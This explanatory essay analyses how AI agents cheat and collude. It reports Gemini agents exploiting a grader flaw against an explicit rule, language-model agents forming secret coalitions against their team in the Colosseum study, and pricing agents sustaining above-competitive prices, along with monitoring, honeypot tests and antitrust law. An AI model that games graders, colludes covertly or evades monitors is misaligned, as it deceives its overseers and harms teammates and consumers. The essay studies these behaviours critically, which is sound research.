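In September 2026, Google DeepMind published a case study in which both cheating and opposition to it spread among AI agents through channels they were allowed to use. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, the researchers gave 71 mathematical problems to 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro and forbade them to bypass the checks. The agents could post on a public board, message one another privately, and read a library of every accepted proof. After 57 minutes they had correctly solved 37 problems. Then an agent called prover-theta found a flaw in the automatic grader, and over the next 27 minutes the group used it to get the other 34 accepted.

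Clark reports that the researchers divided the agents into four roles. Exploiters, who ignored the rule, made up 9%, and another 5% hesitated before cheating. Whistleblowers, who refused and raised the alarm, made up 24%. The remaining 62% never learned of the flaw.

The exploit seems to have spread mainly by diffusion, that is, by one agent imitating another. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that agents looking for good techniques in the library found the fraudulent proofs, worked out the method and saved it in their own reference files. Prover-theta did not have to persuade other agents or respond to those that copied it.

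The copying from the library makes diffusion the better explanation. The timing alone would be weaker evidence. At a constant rate of one discovery in 57 minutes, the group would have made about half a discovery in the next 27 minutes, but 13 other agents cheated. The rate may not have been constant, though, because The Indian Express reports that the cheating began when agents reached harder problems. Since all the agents ran the same model and faced the same grader, several could have found the flaw separately once the easier problems ran out.

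The cheaters also adjusted to one another to some extent. Each problem went to the first agent with an accepted proof, so every fraudulent proof left fewer problems for the others. Some agents that had first refused to cheat began cheating after watching the problems disappear, which put more pressure on the rest. This fits the definition of coordination, but it is the kind that occurs among competitors in a race. Neither Clark nor The Next Web describes cheaters dividing up the problems or agreeing on a plan. The agents' written reasons may differ from the real causes of their decisions, so a better test would replay an agent's decision with the problems still available.

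The opposition is harder to classify. An agent called prover-beta examined the library and warned three peers directly. Another, prover-rho, confirmed the flaw, declined to use it, posted a public warning and filed a report. Any agent that changed its behaviour because of these warnings was responding to another agent. But many of the whistleblowers may have reacted separately to the same evidence and the same rule against cheating. Prover-beta's "boycott", for example, was a note in its journal that it would stop work until integrity was restored. The 24% figure therefore counts agents that objected, and doesn't show how many objected together.

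The reported evidence is a timeline, a count of roles and extracts from what the agents wrote. The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs. But recurrence can't separate diffusion from a common cause if each run has the same model, instructions and grader. Closing the library to a random half of the agents would distinguish the two better. The Next Web also says that cutting off communication would not have prevented the cheating. That is plausible for the first discovery, which didn't need communication, but much less so for agents that learned the method from the library.

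Vaid's network experiments come closer to the missing comparison. In 12 networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the previous work of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, cheating among the other agents rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds when planted honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. Agents were also influenced by more than copying. In a separate experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test raised cheating from 0% to 14%. Cheating also depended on the problem, since none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second one.

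These experiments also suggest why the DeepMind whistleblowers failed. The DeepMind researchers blame a lack of enforcement tools, since agents could not remove a fraudulent proof or penalise its author, and nobody was monitoring their reports. Vaid proposes that warnings become much less effective once the system has accepted a cheat. In the team experiments, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the record marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if the cheat had no label. Every fraudulent proof in DeepMind's library was there because the grader had accepted it. The models and tasks differed, so this explanation remains a guess, but researchers could test it by keeping new proofs out of the library until they passed a second check.

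## Collusion: coordination against a rule or another party

In collusion, the participants benefit from the coordination itself, and the coordination breaks a rule or betrays someone entitled to their independence or loyalty. The agents that cheated in Google DeepMind's study broke a rule, benefited from it and, to some extent, adjusted to one another, but they weren't colluding, because they were competing for the same problems.

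### How the definitions differ

Hammond and colleagues define AI collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. They acknowledge that the word usually refers more narrowly to secretive cooperation at someone else's expense, typically in breach of a law, rule or ethical standard. Their broader definition also covers agents that never competed. For example, two monitoring agents that both earn rewards for quiet shifts are not rivals, but they would be colluding if they agreed to ignore alarms against their owner's wishes.

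Reid and colleagues define algorithmic collusion more narrowly. The agents must act for different principals (the people or organisations they represent), and they must discover, while running, a strategy that serves their own goals but is prohibited by the shared rules. Under this definition, the code writer and tester in the payment example can't collude, because one company owns both. A company that deploys a colluding agent usually gains while consumers lose, so it has little reason to look for collusion. Reid and colleagues therefore want the shared rules to require monitoring.

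A third approach comes from mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for self-interested participants. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the item is worth 100 to one bidder and 80 to the other. If both bid honestly, the first wins, pays 80 and gains 20, and neither could do better by changing its own bid alone. But if the second bidder agrees to bid 10 in return for a payment of 30 from the first, the first bidder's gain rises to 100 − 10 − 30 = 60, the second gains 30, and the seller receives 70 less.

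On this approach, collusion is a joint departure from the behaviour that the rules were designed to produce, and it benefits the group though no member could have gained by departing alone. This definition doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind. The remedy is to change the game, and Hammond and colleagues point to a 2023 framework by Foxabbott and others that does this by altering what agents can do, observe or earn. But we can't tell from the arithmetic whether the bidders did anything wrong. Some sellers allow joint bids, so we have to read the terms of this auction.

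### The same message under two rules

Identical messages can be teamwork in one setting and collusion in another, as these invented examples show.

| Message | Teamwork | Collusion |
|---|---|---|
| "You take the north, I'll take the south." | Both sales agents work for one firm | The agents work for rivals, in a marketplace that bans dividing up customers |
| "I gave this essay a 7. What did you give it?" | The school wants one agreed mark | The school wants two independent marks, and the graders earn a bonus when theirs match |
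| "Skip the late-reply test. The bank is never that slow." | The company lets the writer decide what to test | The company requires the test, and both agents score points for finishing early |

To decide whether agents colluded, an investigator therefore needs the rules in force and the way the agents were scored, as well as the transcript. If the graders get no bonus or other benefit from matching, they have still spoiled the school's independent check, but "carelessness" describes that better than "collusion". If the school never asked for independence, the bonus is just a reward for agreeing.

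### Whether collusion requires intent

One reason to require intent is that it helps predict what happens after a repair. An agent that aims at a forbidden result will probably look for another way to reach it when an engineer blocks the first, while an agent that reached it because it gives way to any objection probably won't. A behavioural definition puts both under one label and counts an overly agreeable tester as colluding, which most people would find strange.

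Collusion should arguably be defined by behaviour because customers pay the higher price whether or not the agents intended to collude. Hammond and colleagues point out that it may be hard to ascribe any intent to simple trading algorithms, so a definition that required intent would exclude them whatever they did to prices. Reid and colleagues add that a colluding strategy can arise without any principal having asked for it. An investigator who required intent might then find none in either the agents or their owners, and would have to conclude that nobody colluded.

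The two definitions require different evidence. For the behavioural one, an investigator has to show that the agents responded to each other, that they did better than in runs where they couldn't respond to each other, and that this breached a rule or duty. The investigator doesn't need to make any claim about what happened inside the model.

A reasonable test of intent in a language model is whether its behaviour depends on the payoff. The experimenter can remove the agents' reward for the forbidden result and see whether they stop, or block their usual route and see whether they find another. Reid and colleagues also recommend honeypot evaluations, which change only what the prompt says about the situation, for example by saying that no monitoring is active. If agents make side deals only when they read that nobody is watching, an innocent habit is a poor explanation, but still a possible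 one, because a mention of monitoring may simply remind a model of the rules. Agents sometimes write plans to collude and then don't carry them out, so a written plan is not conclusive evidence.

The behavioural definition is the better default because it lets an investigator establish collusion without first having to show that it was deliberate, which is a further claim that needs its own evidence.

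### Whether collusion requires secrecy

Colluders often act in secret because they usually want to avoid being stopped, but two agents can also make a deal openly, in a log that nobody reads. Reid and colleagues count open discussion of strategy as one form of collusion, and the easiest to detect. They warn developers not to train agents against the monitor that detects it, since that would encourage less visible forms.

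A private conversation isn't necessarily collusive either. Two agents negotiating for the same buyer need to discuss their highest offer where the seller can't read it. Openness makes consent possible. If the school sees the graders comparing marks and lets them continue, it has arguably given up its claim to independent marks. Concealment is therefore useful evidence of a breach, especially if the agents had no legitimate reason for it, but it isn't part of the definition of collusion.

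### Colosseum's measure of collusion

*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model agents that work as a team to divide up software tasks (in a setting called Jira, after the project-tracking tool), move patients and supplies around hospitals, or schedule meetings. The agents discuss the job before choosing their actions. The experimenters have a formula that scores every combination of choices, so they can find the best one and calculate how the score would have changed if an agent had chosen differently.

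The researchers describe collusion as a coalition of agents coordinating to steer the system away from its intended objective. Their formal definition, in simpler notation, says that a coalition of at least two agents is $\Delta$-collusive if

$$F(b)-F(s,r)\ge\Delta$$

Here $F$ is the score the team is supposed to maximise, $b$ is the best set of choices for the whole team, $s$ is what the coalition chose, $r$ is what everyone else chose, and $\Delta$ is a positive threshold. When the researchers can't find the true optimum, they use the outcome of normal operation instead.

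The formula measures only the team's loss, not coordination or the coalition's gain, so two careless agents that pick the wrong tasks would satisfy it. In one of the paper's hospital conditions, the coalition sabotages the team even at its own expense, which also satisfies the formula. In another, the coalition tries to enrich itself while leaving the team's score unchanged. If it succeeds completely, the loss is zero and the formula isn't satisfied, although most people would call this collusion. As a partial fix, the researchers suggest writing the rules into the score. For example, if two scheduling agents leak a private calendar but still pick the right meeting time, a penalty for leaks makes the breach count as a loss.

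A second measure, the coalition advantage, indicates who benefits. It is the average regret of the agents outside the coalition minus the average regret of those inside, where an agent's regret is how much more it could have earned if it alone had chosen differently.

Suppose three agents each choose one of four tasks, and an agent earns nothing for a task that another has taken. These invented figures show what each would earn:

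| | New feature | Bug fix | Tests | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 8 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Agent B | 2 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Agent C | 10 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

The best division gives A the bug fix, B the tests and C the feature, for a total of 7 + 5 + 10 = 22 points. A and B agree privately that A will take the feature and B the bug fix, and they tell C that the tests are also taken. C therefore takes the documentation. The total is 8 + 6 + 1 = 15, so the team loses 7 points, or 32% of the optimum. Neither A nor B could earn more by switching, so their regret is 0. C could have earned 4 from the tests, so its regret is 3, and the coalition advantage is 3 − 0 = 3.

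If C isn't misled and takes the tests, the total is 18. A and B are each still one point better off than under the best division, and C is six points worse off. But C did as well as it could with the tasks left, so its regret and the coalition advantage are both 0. The measure therefore detects when C is misled, but not when A and B take the better tasks first.

It can also give a high score when nobody colludes. Suppose A and B take their proper tasks and C picks the documentation by mistake. C's regret is 9. A's is 1, because the feature is now available, and B's is 0, so the advantage is 9 − 0.5 = 8.5. A single score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score from a matched control.

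### Plans without gains, and gains without plans

In the main Jira experiment, six agents shared the work, and the researchers gave two of them a private channel. In the unprompted condition, they picked the two at random, left the task instructions unchanged and described the channel neutrally. Another language model rated the messages for collusion from 0 to 5. The researchers compared these ratings and the coalition advantage with those from runs without a private channel, and sorted six models into three categories.

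| Model | Rating of the messages | Coalition advantage | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o mini | Rose | Rose | Direct collusion |
| Kimi K2 Instruct, Kimi K2 Thinking | Rose | Did not rise | Attempted collusion |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini | Did not rise | Rose | Hidden collusion |

Pairs of Kimi agents planned together but, on average, gained no advantage. In one unprompted run, a Kimi K2 Instruct agent named Zelda told its partner that it would claim a coding task on the main board so that a third agent, Francesco, would move to testing. It later reported that the strategy was "working perfectly". To check whether other agents had taken the good tasks first, Nakamura and colleagues let the pair act first. This made no significant difference, so better tasks were available and the pair didn't take them. The researchers attribute this to a lack of ability. Another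 possibility is that the planning was only talk, which the model produced because it seemed to fit a private chat between two partners.

Even Zelda's message is ambiguous. Zelda wrote that the claim "maximizes our coalition value", which sounds like disloyalty to the team, but also that Zelda could do the task at a lower cost than Francesco. If so, a loyal team member might have proposed the same swap. The word "coalition" is odd too, since the researchers say that the prompt contained no hint of collusion.

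The categories are less secure than the table suggests, because each model had only ten runs per condition. If the coalition advantage were equally likely to rise or fall by chance, four or more of the six models would show a rise about a third of the time. "Hidden collusion" is the weakest category, because the pair gained but their messages show no sign that they arranged it. The researchers could test whether the messages mattered by replacing them with messages from an unrelated run.

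The revised paper includes a larger comparison of 19 models, again with ten paired runs each. Adding the private channel raised the average rating of the messages by 0.51 points (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). The coalition advantage rose by 0.31, with an interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the data are compatible with no effect. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that a private channel reliably produces collusive communication across models, but not a reliable gain from the agents' actions.

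Part of the rise in ratings may come from the questions, because two of the three are about attempts to influence agents on *other* channels. Agents that all share one channel have no other channel to plan for, so adding a second could by itself raise the rating.

The researchers also ran GPT-4.1 mini 50 times in each condition, choosing it because it had shown a large gain. The private channel raised its coalition advantage by 2.18 (interval 0.07 to 4.30). They call this result exploratory because of how they chose the model. If the first ten runs are among the 50, the estimate still includes some of the luck that led to the model's selection. The rating of its messages also rose slightly, by 0.13, so "hidden" is a doubtful label for this result.

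In the prompted conditions, the researchers told the two agents that they belonged to a secret coalition and had to maximise their joint reward. With Kimi K2 Instruct, this instruction alone produced a larger advantage than prompts that also encouraged deception. These runs test how well agents collude when told to, so they can't show whether agents would collude without being told. The hospital experiments suggest that the ability to collude depends heavily on the agents' roles. Coalitions that included the agent in charge of supplies reliably achieved their aims, while coalitions of ordinary departments often failed.

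### The missing public channel

The experimenters chose the two agents that might collude, but an investigator of a real system usually doesn't know which agents to suspect. Six agents form 15 possible pairs. If no pair were colluding and each had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 54%. Real tests would overlap, so this figure is only a rough guide, but the problem grows quickly with the number of agents and the size of the coalitions considered.

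A more basic problem is that the private channel both hides messages from the rest of the team and gives two agents more room to talk. The extra communication alone may help them divide their work better, even if they aren't trying to hide anything. The obvious control is to give the same pair an extra channel that everyone can read, with the same number and length of messages allowed, and to use the same task instances.

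That control would not be enough, because public messages also inform the other agents, who may then make better choices. A fourth condition addresses this problem.

| Condition | What the pair is told | What the others receive |
|---|---|---|
| No extra channel | Nothing | Nothing |
| Private channel | Only the two of them can read it | Nothing |
| Public channel | Everyone can read it | Every message |
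| Undelivered channel | Everyone can read it | Nothing |

The gap between the first and last conditions measures the effect of extra room to talk. The gap between the private and undelivered channels measures what the pair does differently when it believes nobody else is reading. Comparing the public and undelivered channels shows how much the others benefit from the information. The undelivered condition misleads the pair, which may become suspicious if nobody ever reacts. The experimenter should check the messages for signs of suspicion.

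The experiment would need many more than ten runs per model. For GPT-4.1 mini, the effect of the private channel was 0.29 standard deviations of the difference between paired runs. Detecting an effect of that size with 80% probability takes about 95 pairs of runs. If secrecy accounted for half of the effect, detecting that half would take about 375 pairs.

The nearest existing evidence is a test of a countermeasure by Nakamura and colleagues, who told pairs of GPT-5.4 mini agents to collude and had a monitor read their private channel and post any coordination it found on the public board. The coalition advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42, although the pair could still talk as much as before. Exposure therefore seems to reduce the advantage of agents told to collude, but the result doesn't show whether the colluders became more cautious or the other agents used the warnings to protect themselves.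 The monitor also flagged any private agreement about who would do which task, whether or not it affected anyone else. That is reasonable if the rules forbid such agreements, but otherwise the monitor would be reporting ordinary teamwork.

### Whether "emergent collusion" is a justified name

An earlier version of *Colosseum* used the name "emergent collusion" for what happened when agents had a private channel but no instruction to collude. The revised version uses "unprompted collusion", which is better. The old name adds almost no information if "emergent" is meant in the broad sense, because collusion always takes more than one agent and is therefore always emergent. In the narrow sense, "emergent" means that the result depends on the agents reacting to each other. Nobody has shown this for the gain in coalition advantage, and the gain itself is uncertain across the 19 models.

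Many of these runs also don't provide enough evidence to call the behaviour "collusion". The experimenters supplied the channel, and the reported instructions contain no rule against using it to divide up tasks. But the agents had a duty to maximise the team's score, so a pair that knowingly sacrificed that score for its own reward would be colluding. To show this for a particular run, the researchers would need the pair's messages and evidence that the team lost and the pair gained relative to the matched control. For most of the 19 models, the results support at most "unprompted private coordination".

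## Tacit and explicit collusion in markets: what economists and courts accept as proof

The *Colosseum* experiments left it unclear whether agents gained anything from a private channel. Gains are easier to measure in a market, because an economist with a model of demand can calculate what the sellers would earn under competition and what a monopolist would earn. But economists and courts disagree about what proof of collusion requires besides a gain. Economists mostly study tacit collusion, which sellers sustain by watching and responding to each other's prices, while courts mostly look for explicit collusion, which sellers arrange by communicating.

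### Why high profits are not enough

The profit index places sellers' profits on a scale from competition to monopoly:

$$\text{index}=\frac{\text{observed}-\text{competitive}}{\text{monopoly}-\text{competitive}}$$

The competitive profit is what the sellers earn when each sets its best price given the others' prices and nobody looks beyond the current round. The monopoly profit is what they would earn if one owner set all the prices. If two shops would make 100 a week under competition and 160 as a monopoly, and they actually make 148, the index is (148 − 100)/(160 − 100) = 0.8, which means they have captured 80% of the extra profit a monopoly would bring.

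*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) argues that prices above the competitive level are not in themselves proof of collusion. It cites a 2008 study by Waltman and Kaymak, in which learning algorithms restricted output, and so raised prices, even when they had no memory and were set to maximize only the current round's profit. Such algorithms cannot punish a rival, yet they restricted output more than algorithms that could. They may have failed to learn the best strategy.

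To an economist, collusion is a strategy of reward and punishment that keeps prices high. Sellers keep their prices high as long as their rivals do, and they respond to undercutting in a way that costs the undercutter more than it gained. In the example of the two shops, each earns 74 a week by colluding instead of 50 by competing. Suppose a shop could earn 100 in one week by undercutting, 26 more than usual. If its rival responds with one week of competitive prices, the undercutter loses 24 and is still 2 ahead. If the response lasts two weeks, the undercutter loses 48 and ends up 22 worse off than if it had kept its price high.

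The threat of punishment deters only a seller that cares enough about future profit. Two weeks of punishment would not stop a shop from undercutting if it valued each week's profit at less than about 65% of the previous week's. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues for this reason that high prices will be harder for AI agents to sustain if some are less patient than others.

### Forcing an undercut

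Price records rarely show what would happen after an undercut, because successful colluders don't undercut. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one. They simulated two firms that chose from 15 prices and remembered only the prices from the previous round. Each firm used Q-learning, a form of trial and error in which an algorithm keeps a table of the estimated long-run value of every price in every situation. After it charges price $a$ in situation $s$ and earns profit $\pi$, it updates one entry:

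$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[\pi+\delta\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves, $\delta$ is the weight on future profit, and $s'$ is the situation that follows. Two firms with 15 prices each can produce 225 situations, so each table has 3,375 entries. The algorithms often try random prices at first, and do so less over time. They have no instructions to collude and can't send messages.

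After hundreds of thousands of rounds, the algorithms typically settled on prices somewhat below the monopoly level, with a profit index of about 0.85. Calvano and colleagues then made one algorithm undercut the other for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and both gradually returned to their earlier prices. The researchers concluded that the algorithms had learned to punish undercutting.

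### High prices from poor learning

A Q-learning algorithm updates only its value estimate for the price it has just charged, so an estimate can stay wrong for as long as the algorithm avoids that price. Suppose an algorithm tried a low price early on, when its rival was also trying low prices, and recorded a value of 6. A high price is now worth 10, so the algorithm keeps choosing it. The low price might be worth 12 against the rival's present behaviour, but an algorithm that has stopped experimenting will never correct the 6. Two such algorithms can keep prices high even if neither would punish the other for cutting its price.

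*Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) summarises simulations by Asker and colleagues in which prices rose even though the algorithms could not react to a rival's past prices, and so could not punish the rival. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) reports that prices fell to the competitive level when these algorithms updated their estimates for all prices at once, including those they had not charged.

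Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then asked whether poor learning could also explain the retaliation that Calvano and colleagues saw. They trained 1,024 pairs of algorithms in nearly the same market and stopped all learning before testing them. After a forced undercut, the rival still cut its price in 1,013 pairs, and prices returned to their old pattern in 1,006. The undercut lost money in 92% of pairs. Further tests, however, made the result look less like deliberate punishment. The price index in the table is the profit index with prices in place of profits.

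| Test | Result | Implication |
|---|---|---|
| Force one firm to raise its price | The other cut its price in 960 of 1,024 pairs | The reaction is not specific to undercutting |
| Start from every possible pair of previous prices | In 914 pairs, prices always ended in the same pattern | They would return after any disturbance |
| Use random tables instead of learned ones | Prices returned in 70% of trials, against 99% for trained pairs | A return to the old price is weak evidence |
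| Match each algorithm with one from another training run | The price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13 | The behaviour depends on the original partner |
| Calculate the best possible plan against the partner | Profit rose by 17.5% on average | A better-planned deviation would pay |

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that no punishment mechanism exists, and that prices stay high because neither algorithm ever tries the profitable deviations. This goes further than their results, because the rival's reaction, whatever produced it, made a one-round undercut unprofitable in most pairs. The disagreement is about which deviations have to be unprofitable. An algorithm that occasionally tries a lower price and then resumes its old strategy would lose money, but a competitor with better software could exploit either algorithm. The gain from the best plan also fell to 10.4% in five pairs trained under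 conditions closer to the original ones.

The reason prices stay high affects the choice of remedy. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) treats the algorithms' learned strategies as an implicit code of punishments, and proposes dismantling those punishments instead of targeting high prices directly. This remedy may not lower prices that persist only because the algorithms have stopped trying other prices.

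More capable algorithms might not have this weakness. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) used neural networks, which can apply what they learn about one price to nearby prices. Learned punishments made 36% of the tested one-round deviations unprofitable. Where punishments did not support the high prices, a seller that deviated typically gained only hundredths of a percent. Most cases therefore fail the economists' test, though a seller would have had little reason to change its price.

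### German petrol stations

Frick's algorithms settled within about 50,000 rounds, compared with about a million for Q-learning. If prices change once an hour, 50,000 rounds take about 6 years and a million take about 114. Q-learning's slow pace is a reason to doubt that the simulations explain anything in real markets.

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, compared stations' margins before and after they adopted the software. In Frick's summary, average margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors both adopted it, and did not change significantly when only one did. The increase took about two years.

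The difference between joint and sole adoption is useful evidence, because software that merely helped a station predict demand should also have benefited a station that adopted it alone. But the researchers could not see which stations used the software, and inferred it from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. They also could not force a station to undercut. Tacit collusion would produce the higher margins, but so could two programs that had each stopped trying low prices.

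### Language models that set prices

A language model needs no long training in a particular market, so it could reach high prices much faster. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, revised August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put pairs of GPT-4 agents in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Each run lasted 300 rounds. In each round, an agent saw both firms' prices and its own sales and profits for up to 100 past rounds, along with notes it had written to itself. The prompt told it to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention collusion. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

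The researchers ran each of two prompts 21 times. In the first, they repeated that profit was important, and in the second, they noted that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales. Prices exceeded the competitive level under both prompts, but the first led to higher prices and to profits close to a monopoly's. A firm could raise its prices towards the monopoly level through wording that looks harmless.

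The researchers first had GPT-4 set prices as a monopolist to check whether it could find a good price. It came close to the best price within 100 rounds in all three runs. This makes poor learning a less likely explanation, although finding the best price is harder when a rival reacts.

The researchers also tested whether fear of a price war kept prices up. They returned the simulation to an earlier round, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had it choose a price again. Over 3,024 trials, the new prices were higher by an average of 0.039, or about 9% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Replacing the plans also erased the agent's other notes, which could have affected the price. But when the researchers inserted sentences about undercutting and erased the same notes, prices fell by 0.038. The plans therefore affect the price, and concern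 about price wars helps keep it high.

The evidence that the agents punish each other is weaker. In the runs with the first prompt, an agent's price was about 0.10 lower for every 1.00 that its rival's previous price was lower. Fish and colleagues say this is consistent with reward and punishment, but it is also consistent with ordinary competition, because a seller usually does best to follow a rival's price part of the way down. Under the study's demand formula, a seller that cared only about the current round would lower its price by about 0.40 if its rival's price were 1.00 lower. Forcing one agent to undercut the other would be a better test, because it would show whether the response makes undercutting unprofitable.

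Telling agents with the second prompt to prefer earlier profits to later ones also had little effect on prices. The average was 1.685, compared with 1.689 without that instruction. If the threat of future punishment sustained the high prices, greater impatience should have lowered them. However, the instruction didn't specify how impatient to be, and these agents wrote about price wars more often.

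In February 2026, the researchers repeated the test of the first prompt with GPT-5.2. The average profit was 27.19, compared with 22.29 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly, for a profit index of 0.43. The average price was 1.79, compared with 1.47 under competition and 1.92 under monopoly, for a price index of 0.71. The two indices can differ this much because high prices are not always profitable, for example when they exceed the monopoly level. Studies that report only prices can therefore overstate how much the sellers gained.

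### Sellers that can talk

Sellers that can exchange messages may collude explicitly. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), Agrawal, Teo and colleagues had five sellers and five buyers, all language-model agents, trade lots of metal over 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer, so the researchers took $90 as the competitive price. Sellers could message one another in only ten of the 20 sessions.

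| | With seller messages | Without seller messages |
|---|---|---|
| Average trade price (95% interval) | $90.52 (88.06 to 92.87) | $87.71 (86.18 to 89.69) |
| Total seller profit (95% interval) | $450.60 (380.92 to 521.33) | $612.82 (385.01 to 919.44) |

Sellers that could talk set higher asking prices, and another language model rated their private reasoning as more cooperative. But their average trade price was only 52 cents above the competitive level, and their average profit was lower than that of sellers that couldn't talk. The higher asking prices probably reduced their sales. The intervals overlap for both measures, so the experiment is better evidence that the sellers tried to coordinate than that they gained from it.

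Pressure from the chief executive raised prices much more than seller messages did. When sellers received a note from the chief executive threatening to decommission them if they failed to maintain healthy margins, the average trade price rose to $96.26. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that this pressure may have led sellers to coordinate, but they also say that each seller may have become less willing to lower its price. The note would then be a common cause of the high prices. Running the same test without seller messages would help distinguish the two explanations.

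*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes another auction experiment, in which some agents explicitly proposed fixing prices. Three buyers and three sellers could message one another over eight rounds, and the prompt did not suggest that they coordinate. One seller proposed that all sellers ask 63 in the next round and that nobody undercut that price. The model o3 scored each game's log for illegality from 0 to 10. The share of games that scored at least 7 ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4.

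These messages are much clearer evidence of an attempted agreement than a pattern of prices would be. But the scores don't show whether the sellers kept to their proposals or earned more as a result. The judge also counted some deals between a seller and a buyer, such as "I'll ask 70, you bid 70." Those may break the rules of a sealed auction, but in most markets agreeing on a price is a normal part of a sale.

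### What United States courts require

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, so a plaintiff has to prove an agreement. Parallel conduct, in which competitors do the same thing at about the same time, is not enough.

In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers claimed that regional telephone companies had agreed not to enter one another's territories. The Supreme Court held that the complaint could not proceed, because each company could have had its own reasons to stay out and the customers alleged no facts that suggested an agreement. *Matsushita v. Zenith* (1986) sets the standard for a later stage, when a judge decides whether the evidence justifies a trial. The plaintiff then needs evidence that tends to exclude the possibility that the defendants acted independently.

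Plaintiffs try to meet these standards with "plus factors", circumstances that, added to parallel conduct, make it more likely that the companies agreed. Courts have no fixed list of these factors, but examples include a motive to conspire, conduct that would hurt a company unless its rivals did the same, and signs of communication, such as a meeting shortly before a price rise.

Economists' proof of tacit collusion can help the defendants, because if retaliation makes undercutting unprofitable, each company has a reason to keep its price high without any agreement. In *In re Text Messaging Antitrust Litigation* (2015), a federal appeals court ruled for mobile-phone companies accused of fixing the price of text messages. It explained that a company may lawfully raise its price in the hope that competitors will follow, as long as the companies haven't agreed to raise prices. But an agreement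 to fix prices is illegal even if it fails, so a plaintiff can prove the violation without showing a high profit index.

### Concerted practice in the European Union

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers concerted practices as well as agreements. In a concerted practice, companies knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation, without going as far as an agreement. Companies are allowed to adapt independently to what their competitors do, so an authority normally has to show direct or indirect contact between them.

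In *Wood Pulp* (1993), the European Commission relied largely on pulp producers' announcements of similar prices at similar times. The Court of Justice held that parallel conduct proves a concerted practice only if coordination is the only plausible explanation. Court-appointed experts found that the market's structure could explain the prices, and the Court annulled the finding that the producers had coordinated them.

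*Eturas* (2016) concerned Lithuanian travel agencies that sold trips through a shared booking system. The system's administrator sent the agencies a message announcing a cap on online discounts and then changed the software to apply it. The Court of Justice held that sending the message did not by itself prove that every agency had read it. But if an agency knew the message's content, a court could presume that it took part unless it had objected publicly, reported the cap to the authorities or rebutted the presumption with other evidence, such as proof that it regularly gave larger discounts.

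The table compares how economists and courts would treat three kinds of evidence, assuming that people made the decisions.

| Evidence | Economists | US courts | EU courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| High prices, but no response to undercutting | Not shown to be collusion | No agreement shown | No concerted practice shown |
| Retaliation that makes undercutting unprofitable, without contact | Tacit collusion | Generally lawful | Generally lawful |
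| A price-fixing deal that brings no gain | Failed collusion | Illegal | Illegal |

Companies that leave pricing to AI may not know which of these situations they are in. Fish and colleagues report that Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official responsible for criminal antitrust enforcement, said in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance".

### Competitors that share software

Competitors may also use the same pricing software, as the travel agencies did. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court held that Las Vegas hotels' individual licences for pricing software from the same company did not by themselves restrain trade among the hotels. The plaintiffs did not claim that the software shared one hotel's confidential information with another.

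Private data were central to the case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department and several states sued the company in August 2024, alleging that landlords gave it private information about their rents and that it used this information to recommend prices to their competitors. In a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' private data to generate recommendations, and to train its models on private data only if the data are at least 12 months old. It also agreed to change features that limited price cuts. A settlement does not establish whether the original practice was illegal.

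The Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act, introduced in the US Senate in January 2024, would prohibit pricing algorithms that can facilitate collusion by using competitors' nonpublic data, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets* (2024).

California has gone further with AB 325, which took effect in January 2026. The law covers pricing methods that two or more people use and that draw on competitors' data, whether public or private. It prohibits using or distributing such a method as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, as well as coercing someone to adopt the recommended price. A complaint under the state's antitrust statute no longer needs to allege facts that tend to exclude independent action, though it must still make a conspiracy plausible. Plaintiffs in California can therefore begin a case with less evidence, but they still have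 to prove the violation.

### Applying these standards to AI components

The courts' caution about parallel conduct applies to any group of AI components. If two monitors miss the same alarm, the cause may be their shared weights rather than collusion, just as shared software may explain similar hotel prices. Investigators can also look for plus factors, such as a monitor giving up a reward that it would give up only if its partner did the same. They can test for this by pairing the monitor with a partner that never reciprocates.

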